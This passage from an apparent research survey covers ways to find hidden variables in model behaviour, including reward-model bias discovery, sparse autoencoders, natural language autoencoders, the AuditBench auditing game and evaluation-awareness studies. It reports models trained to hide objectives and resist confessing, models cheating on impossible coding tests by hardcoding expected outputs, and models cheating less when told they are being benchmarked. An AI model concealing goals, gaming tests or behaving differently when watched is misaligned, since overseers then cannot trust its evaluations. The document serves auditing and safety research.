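Researchers who study reward models, which score other models' answers during training, have the same problem. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal edits of this kind "intractable" and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. *RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose a rewriting model corrects typos whenever it edits an application:

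| Version | Tone | Typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Informal | Yes |
| Rewritten once | Formal | No |
| Rewritten back | Informal | No |

Comparing the original with the formal version mixes the effects of tone and typos. Comparing the formal and informal rewrites avoids this, because neither has typos, but their content can still differ if rewriting has a side effect in only one direction. For example, the rewriting model might mention the applicant's family whenever it writes formally and delete the mention when it writes informally.

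### Patterns written as programs

People can disagree about which texts fit a description such as "formal tone". In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava instead had GPT-4o write each candidate variable as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One program checks whether a sentence contains "never", "not" or a similar word, and another compares the lengths of two sentences.

Programs are more consistent than a model's judgment. When the researchers asked another model, Qwen3-32B, whether texts had particular features, it disagreed with the programs 6% of the time for simple features and 15% of the time for features that combined several conditions.

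Researchers gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI collection in small batches, without the labels that record whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the researchers repaired faulty programs for detecting them and merged duplicates. The researchers then ran every program on all 5,000 pairs. A pattern passed if it was associated with a label in one part of the data (70%) and again in the remaining 30%, which few coincidental associations would do. The researchers chose ten of the patterns that passed.

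### Correlation and reliance

The ten patterns described only the data, so the researchers still had to test whether BERT and RoBERTa relied on them. To do so, they had GPT-4o edit the patterns out of the sentences. The program confirmed that each pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B checked that the correct label had not changed.

Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that a model relied on a pattern if removing it significantly lowered the model's probability for the associated label, by at least 3 points. These are five of the ten:

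| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio in the data | Change in BERT's probability | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
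| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The edits confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six of those nine for RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest correlation, an odds ratio of 10.01, was the only one that the researchers couldn't confirm for either model, so a tester who ranked patterns by correlation would have put an unconfirmed one first.

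That last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had only 27 usable pairs for this pattern, and the average change of 7.4 points was about as large as the change for some confirmed patterns. With so few pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence is stronger for the three patterns that only BERT relied on, because their effects on RoBERTa were below 3 points in all three training runs.

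The edits also have the confounding problem, because GPT-4o usually removed patterns together when several of the ten occurred in the same sentences. The figures may therefore overstate the effect of any one pattern. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 left the correct label unchanged.

On movie reviews, the difference between correlation and reliance was larger. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" had odds ratios of about 5 on average, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than 1 point, and none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect. This shows only that BERT didn't depend on those particular words. It may still use words of praise in general, because an edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive will often substitute another word of praise, and long reviews usually contain several.

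### What a null result leaves open

A search can miss a pattern that the proposer is unable to express. Ravuru and Srivastava found that none of their 95 candidate patterns was associated with people's preferences in one part of RewardBench 2, a set of answers that people had compared for quality. They acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the preferences had no simple pattern or had one that their programs could not describe.

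Programs of this kind can easily count words, so length is a natural candidate. Tone is harder to detect, because a program that looks for slang from a list will miss informal writing that uses none of the listed words. Ravuru and Srivastava name topic and style among the things their method cannot detect.

Still, a language model can propose more than word counts can. In a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, the ten single words most closely associated with toxicity were all insults. The patterns GPT-4o proposed included frequent use of "you" and mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. These mentions covered six of the eight identity groups that people had marked in the data, all except men and women.

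UNMASK needs labeled examples, preferably the ones the target model trained on, and testers of commercial models rarely have those. The bank could use its model's decisions as labels instead. Among sound applications, the model rejects 20% of long ones and no short ones, so a program that counts words would reveal an association. The testers would then need to test edited applications to check whether length caused the rejections or something else that long applications have in common did.

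### Learning from the target's outputs

A proposer with access to the target model's behavior has more information than o3 had. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such a proposer for reward models. Here the target is the reward model, and its inputs are the answers it scores.

The proposer is given two answers to the same question and is told which one scored higher. It then suggests behaviors that might explain the difference, such as dividing a solution into steps. To test a suggestion, another model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. Using these results, He and colleagues trained the proposer to prefer suggestions that passed over ones that failed.

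They then tested it on 300 new pairs of answers. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX:

| Proposer | Suggestions that passed in both directions | Correct predictions of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B before learning from the scores | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B after learning from the scores | 48.4% | 91.6% |

Training on the target's scores made a small model better at this task than the much larger GPT-4o. The first column matters more, because the proposer had already been told which answer scored higher when it wrote its suggestions. Even after training, more than half of the suggestions failed, so testers still need to make the edits.

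He and colleagues also used 50 pairs of answers to look for undesirable preferences in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They found six, including preferences for padding, for repeating details from the question and for precise statements of uncertainty. They then trained the reward model on examples in which the worse answer had these features. Its score on a benchmark of such weaknesses rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the six preferences accounted for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point improvement.

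Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading openly available reward model, often wrongly favors answers with redundant spacing. Few experts would have listed spacing as a factor to test. They also report evidence that this refinement works better than generating many candidates at once and keeping the best.

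### Describing the difference between two sets of texts

A language model can also read two sets of texts and describe how they differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to compare a model before and after it was modified. They gave both versions the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each topic, a language model read about 20 pairs of responses and wrote one description of the difference. Another model then tried to use the description to tell which version had written a new response.

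To check the method, researchers secretly assigned one of 36 personas to one copy of a model. In all 144 runs, at least one description identified the persona, even though the prompts were all about other topics. On average, 65% of the topics led to a correct description.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the descriptions separated the two versions with an average score of 0.94 on new prompts about the same topic and 0.88 on other topics. Real modifications were harder to describe. In a comparison of an ordinary Llama model with a copy trained to reason, 108 of 135 descriptions passed a statistical test, but the average score on the same topic was only 0.74.

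Descriptions that failed to identify the persona usually named a related but less specific trait, and they still scored an average of 0.90 on the same topic. A description can therefore distinguish two sets of texts well without naming what actually makes them different.

Other versions of the method use different checks. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes the difference for each prompt separately, groups similar descriptions and discards a group if fewer than 65% of its descriptions agree on the direction of the difference. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds candidate differences using a model's internal features and accepts one if a judge finds it in one set over 1% more often than in the other. In a small sample, chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

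The bank's testers could apply the same idea to their model's inputs by asking a language model how the rejected applications differ from the accepted ones. But they would need about 2,000 sound applications from real use to get 40 rejections, 20 for writing a description and 20 for checking it. An automated search could produce 40 rejections with far fewer queries, but if many were variations on one application, the description might mention a detail they share, such as the applicant's cousin, instead of tone and length.

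## Can a model's internals reveal what its behavior hides?

On the bank's 64 short, formal tests, the flawed loan model gives the same outputs as a flawless one. The two models may still compute those outputs differently, so testers who can look inside the model have evidence that the outputs don't provide.

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations carry information about the text, such as its language or tone, that later layers can use. Reading them requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

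A model can represent a property without relying on it, so finding a property in the activations only suggests a variable to test. Testers still have to vary it in the input to see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret, probably because a model represents many more concepts than it has numbers in a layer. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) calls this the superposition hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the concepts by rewriting a list of activations, h, as a sum of a few "features":

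ĥ = b + z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + z<sub>M</sub>d<sub>M</sub>

Each direction d<sub>i</sub> is a list of numbers as long as h, and z<sub>i</sub> is how active feature i is. The constant b is the same for every text. There are more features than numbers in h, but most of them should be inactive on any one text. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimizes:

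L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖<sub>0</sub>

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, ‖z‖<sub>0</sub> is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.1, activating a feature lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1.

This formula has no term for the model's decisions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) warns that even a close reconstruction of the activations may not reproduce the model's behavior.

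The features also come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual way of labeling them, in which a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and notes what they share. If those texts all use a lot of slang, the label might be "informal tone".

Such labels can be wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted a few associated tokens into texts that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The bank's testers could check their label similarly by adding "gonna" to a formal letter and writing an informal letter without slang. If only the first letter activates the feature, it detects slang, and the testers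 should vary slang separately from the rest of the tone.

A property that has no feature in one SAE may have one in another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

### From thousands of features to a short list

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, far too many to test one by one. HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, ranks them by how well they predict an outcome. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

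1. An SAE converts each text's embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes the text) into feature activations.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome. One option is LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
3. For each selected feature, a language model compares texts that strongly activate it with texts that don't activate it at all, and describes the difference.

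The bank could use its model's decisions on sound applications as the outcome. In real use, the model rejects 10% of informal applications and 20% of long ones, but none that are formal or short. If the SAE has features for tone and length, both should rank high. The testers would then rewrite applications in all four combinations of tone and length to confirm the effects and find the interaction. This method uses embeddings of the texts instead of the target model's activations, so the bank could also use it on a commercial model.

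The 2026 extension lets testers account for known variables. For example, if informal letters come mostly from people with low incomes, including income in the regression helps show whether tone predicts rejection among people with the same income.

With so many features, some will predict the outcome by chance, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates hypotheses and applies formal statistical tests to them.

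Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Evaluators need to find unknown concepts, but the bank's original 64 tests would not help with the ranking because they contain no rejections for a feature to predict.

### Hiring decisions in a realistic setting

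Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that tests of hiring bias had left out variables that matter. Earlier researchers had given models a resume with short instructions, changed the applicant's name to suggest a different race or gender, and found that telling the model not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with real resumes from information technology workers and four anti-bias instructions. With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates were at most about 2 percentage points.

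They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer's prompt might. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps in the study reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female applicants.

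The effect of the name therefore depends on the company details, the answer format and the selection rule. Testers who kept the short prompt could have tried thousands of names without finding the bias. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain the bias.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. On 63 resumes, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

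Karvonen and Marks chose the company details themselves, without any lead from the activations. They used the model's internals to reduce the bias. For each layer, they computed the average activations for two groups, such as applicants with typically White and typically Black names. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then changed every list of activations v to

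v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 4 and −2, m is 1. Applications at 3.5 and −1 both move to 1, so this direction no longer distinguishes them.

In four openly available models, this edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

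An experiment with colleges shows how such an edit can also suggest new factors to vary. The researchers removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni group. The models favored applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit also removed most of this gap, even though the researchers had derived its directions from a separate set of invented cases. A college can suggest prestige or region as well as race, but this result is fairly good evidence that the models treated it partly as a sign of race. That gives evaluators a reason to vary other cues to race, such as volunteer work or a home address.

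### Comparing a model before and after training

Pope and colleagues compared a model's responses before and after someone modified it. Testers can compare activations in the same way. If the bank fine-tuned a general-purpose model on its own past decisions, the testers can run both models on the same ordinary texts and subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They can translate the average difference into the words it makes more likely. They can also add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. If the model then keeps bringing up slang, the testers have a reason to vary slang in the applications.

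Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this on small models that they had trained to have harmless quirks. The quirks included mentioning submarines whenever the conversation is about the military and preferring Italian dishes whenever the topic is food. Tools generally did better when they compared a model with its original version than when they examined it alone, but the researchers point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural earlier version to serve as a reference. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

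They divide each quirk into a trigger and a reaction. In the first example, military topics are the trigger and submarines are the reaction. If a comparison of activations turns up the word "submarine", the testers have learned the reaction but not which inputs produce it. If they then tested the model on cooking, they would see nothing unusual.

The trigger matters more than the reaction for choosing what to vary, because the bank's testers already know which reaction they are worried about but not what triggers it.

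### Models that describe activations in words

Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). In one example, the target model gives clues to a secret word, "tree", but never outputs the word itself. The trained model identifies the word from the target's activations.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in text without a researcher having to ask a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to turn a list of activations into a short text and the other to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction, as in a sparse autoencoder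 (SAE), but an NLA encodes the activations as ordinary language instead of features.

Their best example of a lead comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word was an obvious possible cause, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

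An evaluator could turn this lead into a factor by varying signs that the writer's first language isn't English. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides more evidence that activations can reveal such variables. Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, was asked to identify the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The model evidently represented these properties but couldn't report them well. This may matter less for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

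An NLA's descriptions contain many false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it might name a particular source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several positions in the text. Themes that recur across many descriptions are therefore a better basis for a test than one striking sentence.

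*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion. A model that reads activations may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, in which case its answer contains nothing that a reader of the text couldn't infer. Text inversion probably doesn't explain all of these models' correct answers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Activation-reading models trained only on the original, unmodified models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, though some of these successes could be guesses from the hints.

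### The auditing game

To find out whether such tools help, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The hidden objective was to please reward models. Marks and colleagues invented a scientific paper that listed 52 things reward models supposedly like, such as chocolate in recipes. They trained the target model on documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

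The teams used SAEs among other tools, but later experiments with AI agents as auditors make SAEs look less useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a study by Bricken and colleagues in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one trained without those documents. The SAE may therefore have helped partly by letting the agents search the training data.

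Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE and an NLA trained only on general text. The SAE revealed individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but didn't help agents find the objective behind them. Agents with the NLA could find the objective without access to the training data. But the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target, so it already contained what the target had learned from the documents.

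The score in this game depended on explaining the behavior, but an evaluator writing tests needs to know which inputs bring it out. They could know that a model's behavior is aimed at getting high scores from reward models and still not think to ask it for a recipe. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual behaviors that agents found.

### AuditBench

One model with one hidden objective is a weak basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

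The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each of the 56 models in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

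| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the target, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Responses with a chosen opening, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
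| Activations shifted toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best settings, another model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time, ran them all on the target and gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques were no better than chat. The variety of the inputs evidently mattered more than the technique. None of the tools in these three settings uses the target's internals.

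SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of model. The five tools that use internals helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On those models, the tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat.

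The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and none did better than chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training most resembles the way real hidden behaviors arise, so a good average across all 56 models is a weak reason to trust a tool.

The results are also less precise than 896 runs would suggest, because the runs cover only 14 behaviors. Clark described the same problem with words. A tool that went from never finding one behavior to always finding it would gain 1/14, or 7.1 points, so the 4.6-point difference between Petri and plain chat could come from the choice of behaviors. The two settings did better on different behaviors. With Petri's conversations, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone,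 but it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. Petri's default seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage and weren't designed to cover all 14 behaviors.

### Why agents miss the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior, regardless of how the agent used it. Tools that did well on this measure didn't always help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

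Agents often underused tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could ask the target to continue plain text, they never did. This partly explains why the tools that wrote and ran many prompts automatically succeeded.

Some tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone rarely raised. Shifting the target's activations toward honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agents then investigated those faults.

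In other cases, the agents had good evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers the tests expect. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never set a task that would have exposed the cheating. They didn't turn the topic into a factor with suitable levels, such as possible and impossible problems.

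When an agent did make that step, a tool could help a lot. One group of models is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on one of these models. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8. The SAE showed features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. An activation oracle raised the number of successful runs to 14, and two of the tools that generate varied prompts raised it to 15.

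With another planted behavior, the agent found the trigger itself. Models with this behavior give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that use internals helped. But when the target wrote messages as the user, it often said it worked at Anthropic. The agent then varied the user's employer and discovered the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

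AuditBench doesn't always require the agent to find what triggers a behavior. Flattery, for example, appears in ordinary conversation, so there is hardly any trigger to find. The agent can also make up to nine wrong guesses without lowering its score, whereas evaluators would have to test each one.

Some planted behaviors may also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B, using prompts meant to trigger each model's planted behavior. Only seven models showed the behavior in more than half of their responses and clearly more often than the unmodified model. The published success rates come from the Llama versions, which may show their behaviors more reliably, but missing a behavior that seldom occurs is weak evidence of a poor auditor.

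### Planted and natural behaviors

A planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted their models so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in response to its trigger, but how easily the tools revealed the quirk still depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. An agent using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk. When the researchers worked the quirk into part of a model's normal training data, which is more realistic, it was usually among the hardest to detect. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

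The best evidence on natural behaviors comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected unexpected behaviors from models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an agent edit each prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short program that produces random numbers. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses when the program's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". In another case, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

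The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. Opus made these predictions either from the conversation alone or with the addition of one of three tools, an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. None of the tools helped. For Gemma, they changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

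Karvonen and colleagues convincingly explain why planted behaviors are different. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, so we would expect to find it in the activations anyway. The same difficulty applies to the loan model. Its activations may well represent tone and length, but they would also represent the applicant's job, city and cousin.

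Testers need to know how a property is connected to the decision, but the tools' output rarely included this. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the NLA's output explicitly described a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they tested whether an NLA could be used to determine if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

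Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, but Opus already had a hypothesis to judge in this experiment. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model can often supply hypotheses too. They described four behaviors from the NLA study to two older versions of Claude Opus, leaving out the NLA's explanations. For every behavior, each version's first three guesses included the right explanation at least 60% of the time.

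That reply is strong when testers have already noticed a strange behavior. It is weaker for testers like the bank's, who have seen 64 correct decisions and no strange behavior to explain. A list of what the model represents could still suggest variables they hadn't thought to vary, such as an applicant's native language.

Testers who already have a behavior to explain may not need the activations, because editing the input is cheap. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' more thorough investigations cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model. They also used the results to train models to predict which edits would change the models' own behavior, and the trained models did about as well as Opus on new cases. Such predictions could help testers decide which edits to try first. But a different model trained on the same results predicted the first model's behavior just as well, so the researchers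 found no sign that a model has special knowledge of what causes its own behavior.

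## What if the hidden variable is whether an input looks like a test?

Suppose the bank's model rejects informal, long applications only when they look real. The testers now know about tone and length, so they include both among their eight factors and write an application for each of the 256 combinations. All 256 follow one template and describe invented people, so they look like a test and the model accepts them.

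Every input that testers construct may look like a test, in which case this variable never changes. Adding factors or using a stronger covering array doesn't vary it if the new applications look just as artificial. It is also harder to set than tone. Anyone can write an informal letter, but to write one that the model treats as real, testers have to know which cues the model uses. The layout, the names or a lack of typos could each reveal the test.

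### Recognizing a test and acting on it

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell evaluation from real use. In an early case from 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted part of its prompt "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a later model recognized a specific benchmark and decrypted its answers.

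AISI's researchers counted models' remarks about being in a test, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Its activations can reveal more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, trained on six openly available models. In every model, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. But neither remarks nor probes show whether a model would behave differently in real use.

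Developers' reports can also leave out how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the judge never saw what the model would have done without the awareness.

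A minimal pair can provide that comparison. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. It cheated in only 7% after peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative. Either the mention of a test or the hint about what it measures could have caused the drop.

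Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations, so tests don't always make a model look safer than it is. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming an objective for the evaluation changed performance substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives.

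Added statements can also have effects that have little to do with tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, sent harmful requests to 35 openly available models with and without such statements, and a judge model counted how often they complied:

| Added statement | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
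| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

If compliance depended mainly on whether the models believed they were in a test, these two statements should have pushed it in opposite directions. Perhaps both made the request sound more serious. The result also depended on the choice of judge, since a simpler keyword search showed almost no effect of either statement.

### How much of the awareness is sensitivity to format?

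Nayan and colleagues also examined whether openly available models recognize tests or only the format tests usually come in. They had 37 models, mostly with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, judge which of 500 chat transcripts came from evaluations. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Of these models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

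Tests often have a distinctive format, such as multiple-choice options, so the researchers then used 5,733 prompts that Viliana Devbunova had built to separate format from context. Some prompts have the style of a benchmark and others a casual style, and each style includes both evaluation prompts and prompts from real use. A model that goes only by style will be wrong in two of the four cases:

| | Benchmark style | Casual style |
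|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation** | "Test" (right) | "Real use" (wrong) |
| **Real use** | "Test" (wrong) | "Real use" (right) |

The researchers obtained valid results from 32 models. The best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on the chat transcripts fell to about the level of guessing:

| Model | Chat transcripts | Two-by-two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
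| Gemma 2 9B | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.644 | 0.491 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |

The two columns come from different texts, so part of the drop could be because the second set was harder. But Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B recognized over 90% of the benchmark-style evaluation prompts and misclassified almost all of the benchmark-style prompts from real use, as we would expect if they judged by format.

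Even the score of 0.622 is weak evidence of anything more. It came from Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, while Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, which is further from chance but below it. Some leftover cue could be affecting the models in different ways. Nayan and colleagues list among their controls classifiers that use only surface features, such as a multiple-choice layout. If one of these classifiers separates tests from real use as well as a language model does, the model's score is no evidence that it recognizes anything deeper.

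Probes can make the same mistake. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), Devbunova found that a standard probe labeled 94.5% of benchmark-style prompts from real use as evaluations. A probe trained on data in which format and context varied separately mislabeled only 7.2% of them, and it still recognized all the casual evaluation prompts. The activations therefore seem to contain information about context as well as format. Neither probe labeled HarmBench's harmful requests as evaluations, so even the better one did not recognize every kind of test.

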